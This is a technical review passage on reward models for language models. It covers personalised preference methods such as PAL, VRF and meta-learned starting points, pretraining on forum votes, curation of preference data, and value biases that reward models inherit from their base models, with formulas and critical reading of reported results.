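$$r_j(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{jk}\,\phi_k(x,y), \qquad w_{jk} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k} w_{jk} = 1$$

Suppose $\phi_1$ favours short responses and $\phi_2$ favours detailed ones. A short response scores 3 points higher than a long one under $\phi_1$ and 1 point lower under $\phi_2$. For someone with weights of 0.5 each, the weighted gap is 1, and the model predicts a 73% chance that they choose the short response. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the gap is −0.6 and the chance is 35%.

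Training adjusts the shared functions and everyone's weights together to reduce the prediction loss. For a new person, the functions stay fixed and only that person's weights change. With K = 5, each person has five weights, four of them free because they sum to one. One small version of PAL has 6.3 million learned parameters. Separate models of that size for 1,000 people would have 6.3 billion parameters in total, while PAL needs the original 6.3 million plus 5,000 weights.

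The formula above describes a variant called PAL-B. In PAL-A, each person has an ideal point, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points, so adapting to a new person again requires learning only K weights.

Because the weights can't be negative, a mixture of the K functions can't represent some preferences. If all K functions reward longer summaries to different degrees, no mixture of them will score shorter ones higher, however many judgements the new person gives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of people appear.

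They also prove a bound on a newcomer's prediction error for a simplified, linear version of PAL-A. With D features, N people in the training data and m judgements from the newcomer, the excess error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With K = 5 and 20 judgements, $\sqrt{K/m}$ is 0.5. Fitting 1,000 separate weights would take about 4,000 judgements to bring the corresponding term that low. The other term is the error in the shared part, and with 1,000 features it becomes small only when N is well above a million. This is an upper bound, so PAL may work with far fewer people, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for datasets of the current size.

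#### Tests with constructed preferences

The best-known result for PAL comes from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues used a variant in which summary length determines preferences, with a majority group preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. With K = 2 and ten judgements from each newcomer, the larger version of PAL predicted 91.6% of newcomers' choices, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs with different random seeds. A smaller version predicted 74.7%, ordinary direct preference optimisation 55.4%, and a personalised form of direct preference optimisation 55.3%.

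The 36-point gap is far larger than the spread between seeds, but the personalised baseline treats all newcomers alike and so did not use their ten judgements. The task is also about as easy as personalisation can be, since the judgements only have to show which of two groups the newcomer belongs to.

On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, PAL beat the best earlier model by about two points. It did so even with K = 1, which gives everyone the same reward function, so personalisation can't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues point out that many preference datasets come from annotators who followed a strict rubric, which removes much of the difference between people. They then created artificial differences by adding red or blue filters to the images and assigning each group of users a favourite colour. On the most heavily filtered version, PAL reached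 95.2% and a single shared model reached 75.4%.

#### A graph of similar people

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) models a newcomer's preferences using existing users with similar tastes. It builds a graph in which people and responses are nodes and each judgement adds a positive edge to the chosen response and a negative edge to the rejected one. A neural network passes information along the edges, so two people who have never judged the same response can still influence each other's representation through a third person. A newcomer's representation is a weighted average over existing users who liked some of the same responses, with more weight on those whose predicted choices match the newcomer's judgements. Choi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated users in four groups, each group caring about a different quality such as honesty or helpfulness. For 100 new simulated users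 with 16 judgements each, accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 55.7% for one shared model, 57.1% for PAL, and 61.3% for separate models trained with knowledge of the groups. The standard deviations over three seeds were at most 0.6 points. With two groups and eight judgements, CoPL beat the shared model by only 1.1 points, about twice the spread between seeds. The method also needs different people to judge some of the same responses. All the simulated users drew from the same 25,993 pairs, but in most real preference datasets each response appears in only one comparison, so nothing in the graph connects one person to another.

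### An encoder that outputs a distribution

PAL's weights are point estimates, so they don't indicate whether a newcomer has given two judgements or two hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VRF, which keeps the weighted sum of K reward functions but trains a neural network, called an encoder, to produce the weights. The encoder takes a person's judgements as input and outputs a normal distribution over that person's tastes.

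A language model first turns each judged pair into a list of features, and a small network converts these into a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in a 64-dimensional space of tastes. VRF then combines the judgements, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

This is the precision weighting of the hierarchical model without a term for the population average. The population comes in through the K reward functions, each of which has its own normal distribution in the same space, with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The closer a person is to a function, the more weight the function gets:

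$$d_k = \tfrac{1}{64}\big(\lVert\mu_u-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma_u-\sigma_k\rVert^2\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-d_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

Here T is a constant that controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest function.

To predict a choice, VRF computes the reward gap $\Delta_k$ under each function, then the weighted mean m and weighted variance s² of those gaps. The variance pulls the predicted probability towards 50%:

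$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

The earlier example had gaps of 3 and −1. With equal weights, m is 1 and s² is 4, so the prediction falls from 73% to 65%. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it falls from 93% to 89%.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability on held-out judgements from the same person. An extra term keeps the K functions apart in the space of tastes, and a small penalty keeps people's distributions close to those of the functions. The trained encoder computes a new person's weights directly, without further fitting. This takes 0.6 milliseconds per person once the language model has processed the judgements, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by gradient descent.

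#### What the variance measures

VRF's confidence depends less directly on the number of judgements than its name suggests. The uncertainty about the person, $\sigma_u$, affects the weights only through its distance from each $\sigma_k$. If every function has the same $\sigma_k$, that distance is the same for all of them and cancels out. Two people with the same $\mu_u$ would then get identical predictions, even if one had given a single judgement and the other fifty.

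The variance s² measures how much the reward functions disagree about a pair. Someone whose hundred judgements show that they value brevity and detail equally gets the same 65% as someone whose equal weights only reflect a lack of data. More judgements would reduce the uncertainty about the second person but not the first, so s² mixes epistemic uncertainty with the person's real breadth of taste.

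Contradictory judgements don't raise $\sigma_u$ either. If two judgements have means of −5 and 5 and standard deviations of 1, the combined standard deviation is 0.71, the same as if the means agreed. In Lee and colleagues' example, two people have ten judgements each, and the one with more varied tastes has the higher uncertainty. Under their formula, this difference must come from the standard deviations the encoder gave to each judgement.

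Dividing by a positive number does not change which response scores higher, so the variance term affects accuracy only through training, where it reduces the correction from pairs on which the functions disagree.

#### Simulated newcomers

The largest gains are on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. Ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt, and each simulated user is a random weighting of the ten scores. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model. With nine judgements per new user, VRF reached 95.1% (standard deviation 0.3 over five seeds), compared with 90.5% (0.4) for one shared model and 89.3% (0.1) for PAL.

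The 4.6-point gain is many times the spread, but these users' preferences were constructed as weighted sums of a few reward functions, which is how VRF models people's preferences. Each test pair also consists of the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight. Most such pairs are easy, so a model that ignores the user is right nine times out of ten.

### A learned starting point

Meta-learning methods can leave the form of the reward model unchanged and choose its initial parameters so that a little training on a new task goes a long way. The usual algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. For each earlier task i, it takes one or more gradient steps from the shared starting point ψ on some of the task's judgements, then measures the loss on others:

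$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{adapt}}(\psi), \qquad \min_\psi \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\psi_i)$$

Training aims to minimise the loss *after* adaptation, so a starting point that predicts badly on average can still be good if one step from it fixes the errors on each task.

#### Robot tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied this to Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and pushing blocks. They trained the starting point on ten tasks, each in 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons of short clips of behaviour. They then trained the robot on six new tasks, with budgets of 200 comparisons for closing a window or a door, 500 to 1,000 for three others, and 2,500 for the hardest. They let all of the reward network's parameters change for each new task.

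The robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the new tasks over five seeds. PEBBLE, a method that learns each reward function from scratch, needed about 20 times as many comparisons for similar results and mostly failed with the smaller budgets.

A computer generated all these labels from the true reward function. The earlier tasks used 1.5 million comparisons in total, and the method saved an average of about 15,500 comparisons on each new task. If people had to supply the labels, the method would start to save work only after roughly a hundred new tasks. The method makes sense when comparisons from earlier tasks already exist or take almost no work to collect.

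The tests with people were small. One expert trained robots on four tasks, with 36 to 100 comparisons per task and two runs per method. The robot learned to close a window with the new method but not with PEBBLE. On closing a door, however, starting from the earlier tasks seems to have hindered learning, because it favoured taking hold of the handle first when slamming the arm into the door is enough. In another test, four people gave 48 comparisons each on a simpler reaching task. The method did better than PEBBLE for all four, but its results got worse when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

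Hejna and Sadigh also transferred policies trained in simulation to a real robot arm. When reaching for a target, the arm stopped 6 cm away on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE, though they had defined success as stopping within 2.5 cm.

Whenever new comparisons arrived, the researchers reset the reward model to its learned starting point and adapted it again to all the comparisons so far. This worked better than continuing from the current parameters, which makes sense if the starting point acts as a prior, because a posterior combines the original prior with all the data.

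#### How a starting point acts as a prior

Grant, Finn and colleagues showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) that MAML can be understood as approximate inference in a hierarchical model. With a single parameter θ, the connection takes only a few lines of algebra. Let $\hat\theta$ be the best fit to the newcomer's own judgements and V its sampling variance, so that the loss is $(\theta-\hat\theta)^2/2V$. Each gradient step of size α multiplies the distance to $\hat\theta$ by $1-\alpha/V$. After s steps from a starting point $\theta_0$, the estimate is

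$$\theta_s = \omega_s\hat\theta + (1-\omega_s)\theta_0, \qquad \omega_s = 1-\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{V}\right)^s$$

This is the shrinkage formula with $\theta_0$ in place of the population mean. Stopping early leaves the estimate partway between the starting point and the value that best fits the newcomer's data. When the steps are small, sα acts roughly like the between-task variance τ², so taking more steps is like assuming that people differ more.

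Gradient descent only approximates the correct weighting. In the rating example from the previous section, where τ² was 100, the correct weights on a person's own ratings were 0.2 after one rating, 0.5 after four and 0.9 after thirty-six. Fourteen gradient steps of size 5 give 0.16, 0.51 and almost exactly 1. Gradient descent from a fixed starting point therefore gives the prior too little weight when there is a lot of data. If the loss is an average over judgements instead of a sum, the pull towards the starting point doesn't weaken as judgements accumulate unless the developer takes more steps.

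Meta-learning also produces a single value of θ instead of a posterior distribution, so there is no standard deviation to show whether the estimate depends mostly on the newcomer's judgements or on the starting point. It doesn't estimate τ² separately either. The step size and the number of steps, which a developer usually chooses, determine how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the starting point. Hejna and Sadigh learned the step size from the earlier tasks, which is closer to estimating τ² from data. The loss of a network with many parameters isn't quadratic, so the formula describes it only near a minimum.

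#### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, combine a learned starting point with PAL's idea of shared reward functions. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses just two functions. For each person in the training data, it adapts the functions' two weights on 10% of that person's judgements and measures the loss on the other 90%. It uses that loss to update the shared functions and the common starting weights $w_0$. People whose choices remain hard to predict after adaptation count for more in the update. For a new person, the method starts at $w_0$ and takes one or a few gradient steps on the two weights.

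The researchers' own ablation shows how much the common starting point matters. On PRISM, the dataset Raj used, accuracy for newcomers was 64.9% with the full method, 64.2% with one reward function for everyone, and 63.1% when each person's weights were trained independently. With so few judgements per person, fitting even two weights without that starting point was less accurate than ignoring the differences between people.

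### Results on real people

Both recent studies include two datasets of real people's judgements and compare their method with a shared Bradley–Terry model. They also reran PAL, LoRe, which mixes shared reward functions as PAL does, and VPL, an earlier encoder method. The table gives percentage accuracy on newcomers, with the standard deviation over five seeds for Lee and colleagues and over 20 random splits for Cai and colleagues. Newcomers gave about ten judgements each on PRISM in the first study, and 50 each on TL;DR in both. The TL;DR labels are the annotators' actual choices, not preferences constructed from length.

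| Method | PRISM, Lee and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | TL;DR, Lee and colleagues | TL;DR, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 60.2 ± 0.9 | 64.2 ± 0.6 | 60.4 ± 0.6 | 68.2 ± 0.8 |
| PAL | 60.8 ± 0.9 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 60.6 ± 0.4 | 66.7 ± 0.9 |
| LoRe | 59.7 ± 0.9 | 63.1 ± 0.8 | 61.0 ± 0.7 | 68.8 ± 1.1 |
| VPL | 58.8 ± 1.0 | 64.0 ± 1.2 | 56.7 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 1.0 |
| VRF | 61.6 ± 0.5 | – | 62.4 ± 1.1 | – |
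| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 64.9 ± 0.4 | – | 69.5 ± 0.8 |

The gains of 5 to 36 points on constructed preferences shrink to between 0.7 and 2 points. The older methods do no better than the shared model in most columns, and PAL is clearly worse in two of them.

On PRISM, VRF beats the shared model by 1.4 points, which is more than the spread between seeds and about three standard errors if the five runs are independent. It beats PAL by 0.8 points, which is less than two standard errors. Meta Reward Modeling beats the shared model by 0.7 points, which is about one standard deviation for a single split but about four standard errors over 20 splits. However, all the splits draw on the same 1,287 people, so the standard error is a poor guide to how the method would do with a different group. On TL;DR, each split has only 20 newcomers.

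Cai and colleagues emphasise a higher result, 65.2% on PRISM, using features from a newer pretrained reward model. The table gives their result with the older features, which the baselines also use.

The choice of features matters more than personalisation. Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while Cai and colleagues took features from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had already been trained extensively on preferences. The studies prepared the data slightly differently, but Cai and colleagues' shared model is four points better on PRISM and almost eight points better on TL;DR. A developer with a weak general reward model would probably gain more by replacing it than by adapting it to each person.

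It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from adapting to the newcomer. Lee and colleagues report that VRF's lead over PAL on PRISM is largest, at 1.9 points, when newcomers have given only one judgement. One judgement gives very little information about a person, so most of that lead probably comes from better predictions for the average person. Removing the variance term from VRF's training lowers its accuracy on newcomers from 61.6% to 58.1%, below the shared model's, even though the weights still adapt to each person.

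Meta Reward Modeling raises a similar question. On PRISM, its inner step uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and the first step of standard Adam moves each parameter by about the learning rate. Changing the weights on the two reward functions by 0.001 would rarely reverse a prediction unless the functions produce very large scores. But Cai and colleagues find that accuracy improves steadily as newcomers give more judgements, so adaptation does seem to help. Giving each newcomer someone else's weights would test how much of the accuracy comes from adapting to the individual.

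VRF may improve calibration more than accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the shared model. On TL;DR, with 150 training judgements for each person in the training group, VRF's gap was slightly larger (12.2 against 11.6).

#### The worst-served people

Because an average gain could hide large benefits for people with unusual tastes, Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the people whose choices the model predicted worst. Among newcomers on PRISM, accuracy was 37.9% for the worst tenth, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. Removing the extra weight on hard-to-predict people lowered these figures by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 points, no more than the spread between splits.

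Small test sets produce accuracies this low, some below the 50% expected from guessing, even when the model predicts everyone equally well. Each person has about nine test pairs in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, and probably a similar number here. If the model had a 65% chance of being right on every pair for every person, the worst tenth of people would average 37% by luck alone, the worst fifth 42% and the worst half 53%. The reported accuracies are almost the same, so they are no evidence that the model serves some people worse than others. Finding such people would take many more test judgements from each person.

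## Does a reward model trained on many tasks at once work on tasks it has not seen?

In the tests with newcomers, a stronger general reward model seemed to help more than adapting to each person, and most developers focus on the general model. They train one large network on judgements from every subject and annotator, with no variable for the task or the person. The network has to infer from the prompt what kind of answer people want, even on subjects missing from the training data.

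### How a language model acts as a prior

A reward model's performance on a new subject depends largely on the features it had before it was trained on any judgements. Suppose a developer freezes a pretrained language model and trains only a final layer, so that $r(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where φ is the list of features that the language model computes and w is a list of weights. The developer adds a small penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, to the summed loss. The weights that minimise this total are the peak of the posterior under a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight.

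That prior also links queries to each other. Let $\Delta_a$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in query a, so that the reward gap is $g_a = w^\top\Delta_a$. Before any judgements, the gaps on two queries have the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_a, g_b) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Delta_a^\top\Delta_b$$

As with the correlated weights for brevity and bluntness, judgements on a programming query shift the estimate for a legal query if the two gaps are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the prediction for the legal query stays at 50%.

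The language model therefore determines which tasks share information, as a kernel does in a Gaussian process. Unlike a hierarchical prior, the prior it implies isn't based on an estimate of how much people's reward functions differ between tasks. Developers also usually adjust the rest of the network, so the formula is only a rough guide to real reward models.

### From forum votes to preference pairs

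Public forums contain millions of judgements that developers don't have to pay for. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic used them for an extra training stage called preference model pre-training. They first trained language models on ordinary text. They then trained them to predict preferences, first in data from Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), and then in the smaller dataset of interest. The Wikipedia data came from vandalism that editors had quickly reverted.

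The researchers tested whether an extra stage of training on forum votes helped models that were then trained on 500 or 5,000 pairs from tasks such as comparing summaries and making ethical judgements. The extra stage clearly improved accuracy for large models (up to 52 billion parameters). The experiments showed that forum votes could make later training more efficient, but not how far a model trained on votes alone would generalise.

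Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team studied that question at a much larger scale in *WorldPM* (2025). They treated each forum post as a prompt and randomly drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). A reply got one extra vote if the person who asked the question had accepted it. The reply with more votes became the chosen response. In one example, a beginner asks where to find freelance web work, and a reply with 11 votes is chosen over one with 8, though both give sensible advice.

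Most posts had a single reply and produced no pair. Stack Exchange still supplied about 15 million pairs.

The researchers checked whether pairs with nearly equal votes were too noisy to use. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, training on pairs one or two votes apart gave 79.9% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for pairs at least 11 votes apart. On another test, RM-Bench, the closer pairs did better, with 75.2% compared with 71.1%. The researchers kept pairs with both small and large margins.

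### What 15 million pairs taught the models

The team trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once, then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from outside the forums. The table shows how the loss changed as training data increased.

| Type of test | What decides the correct answer | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | One response has a planted error or misses the question | Falls | Falls | Falls |
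| Objective (6 sets) | A verified answer in mathematics, code or science, or an instruction that can be checked | No improvement | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | The preference of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The objective results are good evidence of transfer, since training on votes for forum replies taught the largest model something about which of two chatbot answers is correct. They also show that transfer depends on the underlying language model. A small model may be unable to recognise a correct proof, so it can't learn that voters preferred the proof for being correct.

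In safety tests, the models became better at judging responses to harmful requests, but late in training their loss rose on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game.

At about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped and its gradients briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. This happened in one training run, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

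### Why the subjective tests stayed flat

The researchers attribute this mainly to style. Many annotators like long, heavily formatted answers, while the model relied less on length and formatting as its training went on. Early in training, it was right on 82% of forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second.

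To separate style from content, the researchers predicted each test label from

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^\top Z$$

where D is the reward gap and Z contains the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They fitted α and β to the test labels. If annotators like long answers, β captures that preference, and the model loses less for not sharing it.

With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, so style explains part of the result. But the loss still didn't fall with more training data. The loss didn't trend downward on HelpSteer2, the test set from trained annotators, either, and the correction made almost no difference there.

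Overconfidence is another possible cause, though fitting α should correct for it by rescaling the reward gaps. If 73% of people prefer response 1, increasing its reward gap over response 2 from 1 to 2 raises the expected loss from 0.58 to 0.67, even though the ranking stays the same.

Disagreement between people also limits how far the loss can fall. When 70% of people prefer one response, the lowest possible loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. But the models don't seem to have reached that limit. After training on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 62.8% of choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Skywork-Reward-V2, a later 8-billion-parameter model, reached 77.3% on the same benchmark, though some of its training data may have come from the same site.

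The most likely remaining explanation is that forum voters and chatbot users want partly different things. A test in which the reward models picked the best of 256 responses is consistent with this. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is told to look for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to choose the output that people would prefer, the largest model did best after 0.6 million. Training on more votes can therefore make a model better at predicting what forum users prefer without improving its predictions for the people a developer wants to serve.

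### One subject or many

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared sources by training the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. They also trained it on separate sections of Stack Exchange. The table shows percentage accuracy, and the last column averages their results on five benchmarks.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena choices | Objective tests | Average of five benchmarks |
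|---|---|---|---|
| All of Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics section only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| Programming section only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 62.3 |

A model trained only on votes on mathematics did almost exactly as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. The researchers conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject.

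Sections of Stack Exchange differ by a few tenths of a point on average, but the forums differ by about nine points, so the community seems to matter more than the subject. However, all the sections have similar rules and voting customs, and their users mostly reward correct, relevant answers, as many of the benchmarks do. Comparing the sections therefore provides little evidence about tasks where people want something else, such as writing a letter of condolence.

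#### What filtering does

The researchers also tried removing votes that looked wrong. They scored the pairs with an existing reward model and dropped those where the rejected reply scored higher. This raised the Quora average from 62.8% to 72.2%, but the Stack Exchange average only from 71.7% to 72.5%.

The dropped votes were not necessarily mistakes. After filtering, every remaining label matches the existing reward model's prediction, so the new model partly learns to copy that model. When the researchers instead trained on the Stack Exchange pairs where votes and the reward model disagreed most, accuracy fell to 37.3% on Chatbot Arena choices and 15.8% on RewardBench. Every label in those pairs is the opposite of the existing model's prediction, so the new model learns to reverse those predictions. Because the existing model does well on these benchmarks, a model that does this would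 do badly whether or not the votes were mistaken. Wang and colleagues decided against filtering because they wanted to model people's votes, not another model's predictions.

### Starting from forum votes

A developer can also take a model trained on forum votes and train it further on judgements about chatbot responses. The researchers did this with three datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the 72-billion-parameter model started from WorldPM instead of the ordinary language model. The averages are calculated from the researchers' style-corrected scores.

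| Type of test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

As with any prior, the starting point matters less as new judgements accumulate. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, so size may not explain the whole trend. Changes below one point could easily be noise, because each figure comes from single training runs.

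The gain on subjective tests is small but positive with all three datasets. The model therefore learned features from forum votes that help predict chatbot users' preferences, although training on the votes alone gave those features the wrong weights. Adding a few thousand judgements from the people whose preferences the model is meant to predict can partly correct the weights.

Wang and colleagues also trained two reward models on Alibaba's in-house preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train the language model QwQ-32B. On five in-house tests, QwQ-32B scored between 1.1 points (open questions) and 7.9 points (code) higher with the reward model that started from WorldPM. An AI judge assigned these scores, so they don't directly measure how much more people would like the responses.

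### More data or better data?

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI built a reward model by selecting and relabelling public preference data. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. Language models had produced many of the original labels, so the data only partly record human judgements.

The selection has two stages. In the first, people check a set of "gold" pairs under strict rules. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Language models label a larger "silver" set, which trains the reward model, and the gold pairs test it. When the reward model gets a gold pair wrong, the system retrieves eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. When it is right with probability p, the system retrieves

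$$k = \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$$

pairs, so a correct prediction made with 60% confidence brings in four and one made with 90% confidence brings in one. Language models then label these pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage involves no people. If the best reward model so far ranks a pair the same way as its existing label, the system keeps the label. Otherwise, language models relabel the pair, again with gold pairs as examples. The system also filters pairs with a separate reward model trained only on the human-checked pairs.

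#### Separating quantity from quality

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of data volume on an early version of their mixture, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model they had started with. With curation, in which a person or a program checked the pairs, accuracy kept rising as the team added data, and a model trained on 1.8% of the mixture (about 290,000 pairs) beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

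Another experiment compared methods of checking within a single round. Selection by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human selection raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models alone.

The instructions given to annotators also mattered. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 with data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to the prompt should contain, and 74.2 when they had the full rules and tools. Each group of annotators worked on a different subset, and the subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the smallest gain, 0.4 points, could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is too large to explain that way.

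The full procedure also changes what a judgement measures, because an annotator who searches for facts and runs code is reporting which answer is correct more than which one they like. This probably explains part of the improvement on benchmarks with verified answers. It is less clear that the procedure would help with matters of taste.

The automatic stage has the same problem as filtering forum votes, because a pair is more likely to keep its label if that label already matches a reward model's prediction. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of pairs they had discarded. Adding the reversed pairs raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8% to 88.6%. The gain shows that the reversed labels match the benchmarks better than the original labels did, but some of those benchmarks' labels also come from language models.

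### The structure of a preference dataset

Preference datasets differ in how their comparisons connect, as well as in amount and quality. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) represent a dataset as a network whose nodes are the possible responses. Some edges join two responses that someone has compared. Others join responses that the pretrained language model treats as similar, so that learning the reward of one gives information about the other.

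To estimate the reward gap between two responses that nobody has compared, the model must follow a path between them, and each edge on the path adds uncertainty. Suppose a step between similar responses has a variance of 0.5 and a comparison has a variance of 3.3. A path with one comparison and a similarity step on either side of it then has a variance of 4.3. Adding a second, independent path of the same kind would halve the variance to about 2.1. If the language model represents similarity poorly and each similarity step has a variance of 5, a single path has a variance of 13.3.

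Most responses appear in only one comparison. Without the language model's edges, the network would therefore consist of separate pairs, and a judgement would give no information about responses outside its own pair.

#### Trees of responses

Qiu and colleagues use this network to compare two ways of generating responses. A developer can write each response independently or build a tree, in which responses share a beginning and then branch. They prove that trees can reduce uncertainty when possible responses are very diverse and there are few judgements. In that case, the ratio between their upper bounds on uncertainty for independent and tree-based responses grows like

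$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n}$$

where n is the number of comparisons and α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly responses become similar as you divide them into smaller groups. When the language model's similarity edges add almost no uncertainty, independent responses can do better instead.

The formula describes very large datasets and leaves out constant factors. With 20,000 comparisons, it gives 1.4 for an α of 0.5 and 0.9 for an α of 0.7, so a developer can't use it to predict which design will perform better in practice. The proof also considers responses to one fixed prompt, so it addresses generalisation to new responses. Applying it to new tasks requires assuming that similarity edges also connect different prompts.

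The researchers tested trees on chatbot conversations, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, with about 20,000 comparisons for each. They then used the resulting reward models to train 7-billion-parameter language models. Responses from models trained with the tree data won 74% of comparisons on conversations, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries.

GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so these are wins by GPT-4's standards. The tree also changed the labelling. When two responses shared a beginning, GPT-4 received the beginning as context and compared only what followed, which may have made the comparison easier. The experiment supports collecting data this way but doesn't show that the connections in the network caused the improvement.

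### What reward models inherit

If a pretrained language model acts as a prior, reward models built on different language models should differ even when trained on the same judgements. The Skywork results show this for accuracy, with the version built on Llama-3.1-8B averaging 85.8% and the version built on Qwen3-8B averaging 79.3% after training on the same 26 million pairs.

Reward models also differ in which values they score highly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work by members of the team found that one developer's Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the same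 developer's Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, even though both had been trained on the same preference data.

Across 54 such questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The original language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words before reward-model training.

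Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, but models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

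Two models published by other developers showed a large gap after more than 630,000 judgements. The developers deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities during training, which may also have preserved its values.

These questions are very different from most of what annotators judge. A dataset full of programming and homework help contains little evidence about whether love matters more than freedom, so the prior probably determines the answer. The same could happen on any subject the judgements don't cover, and the reward model would still return a score. But the study looked mainly at one-word answers, so it is less certain how much these differences affect scores for a full page of advice.

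The starting model also affects how uncertain a reward model appears to be, since copies built on the same language model can agree merely because they share its biases.

### Tests on less familiar preferences

High scores on the older benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on new tasks. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on seven newer tests. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their scores are not independent evidence that a method generalises.

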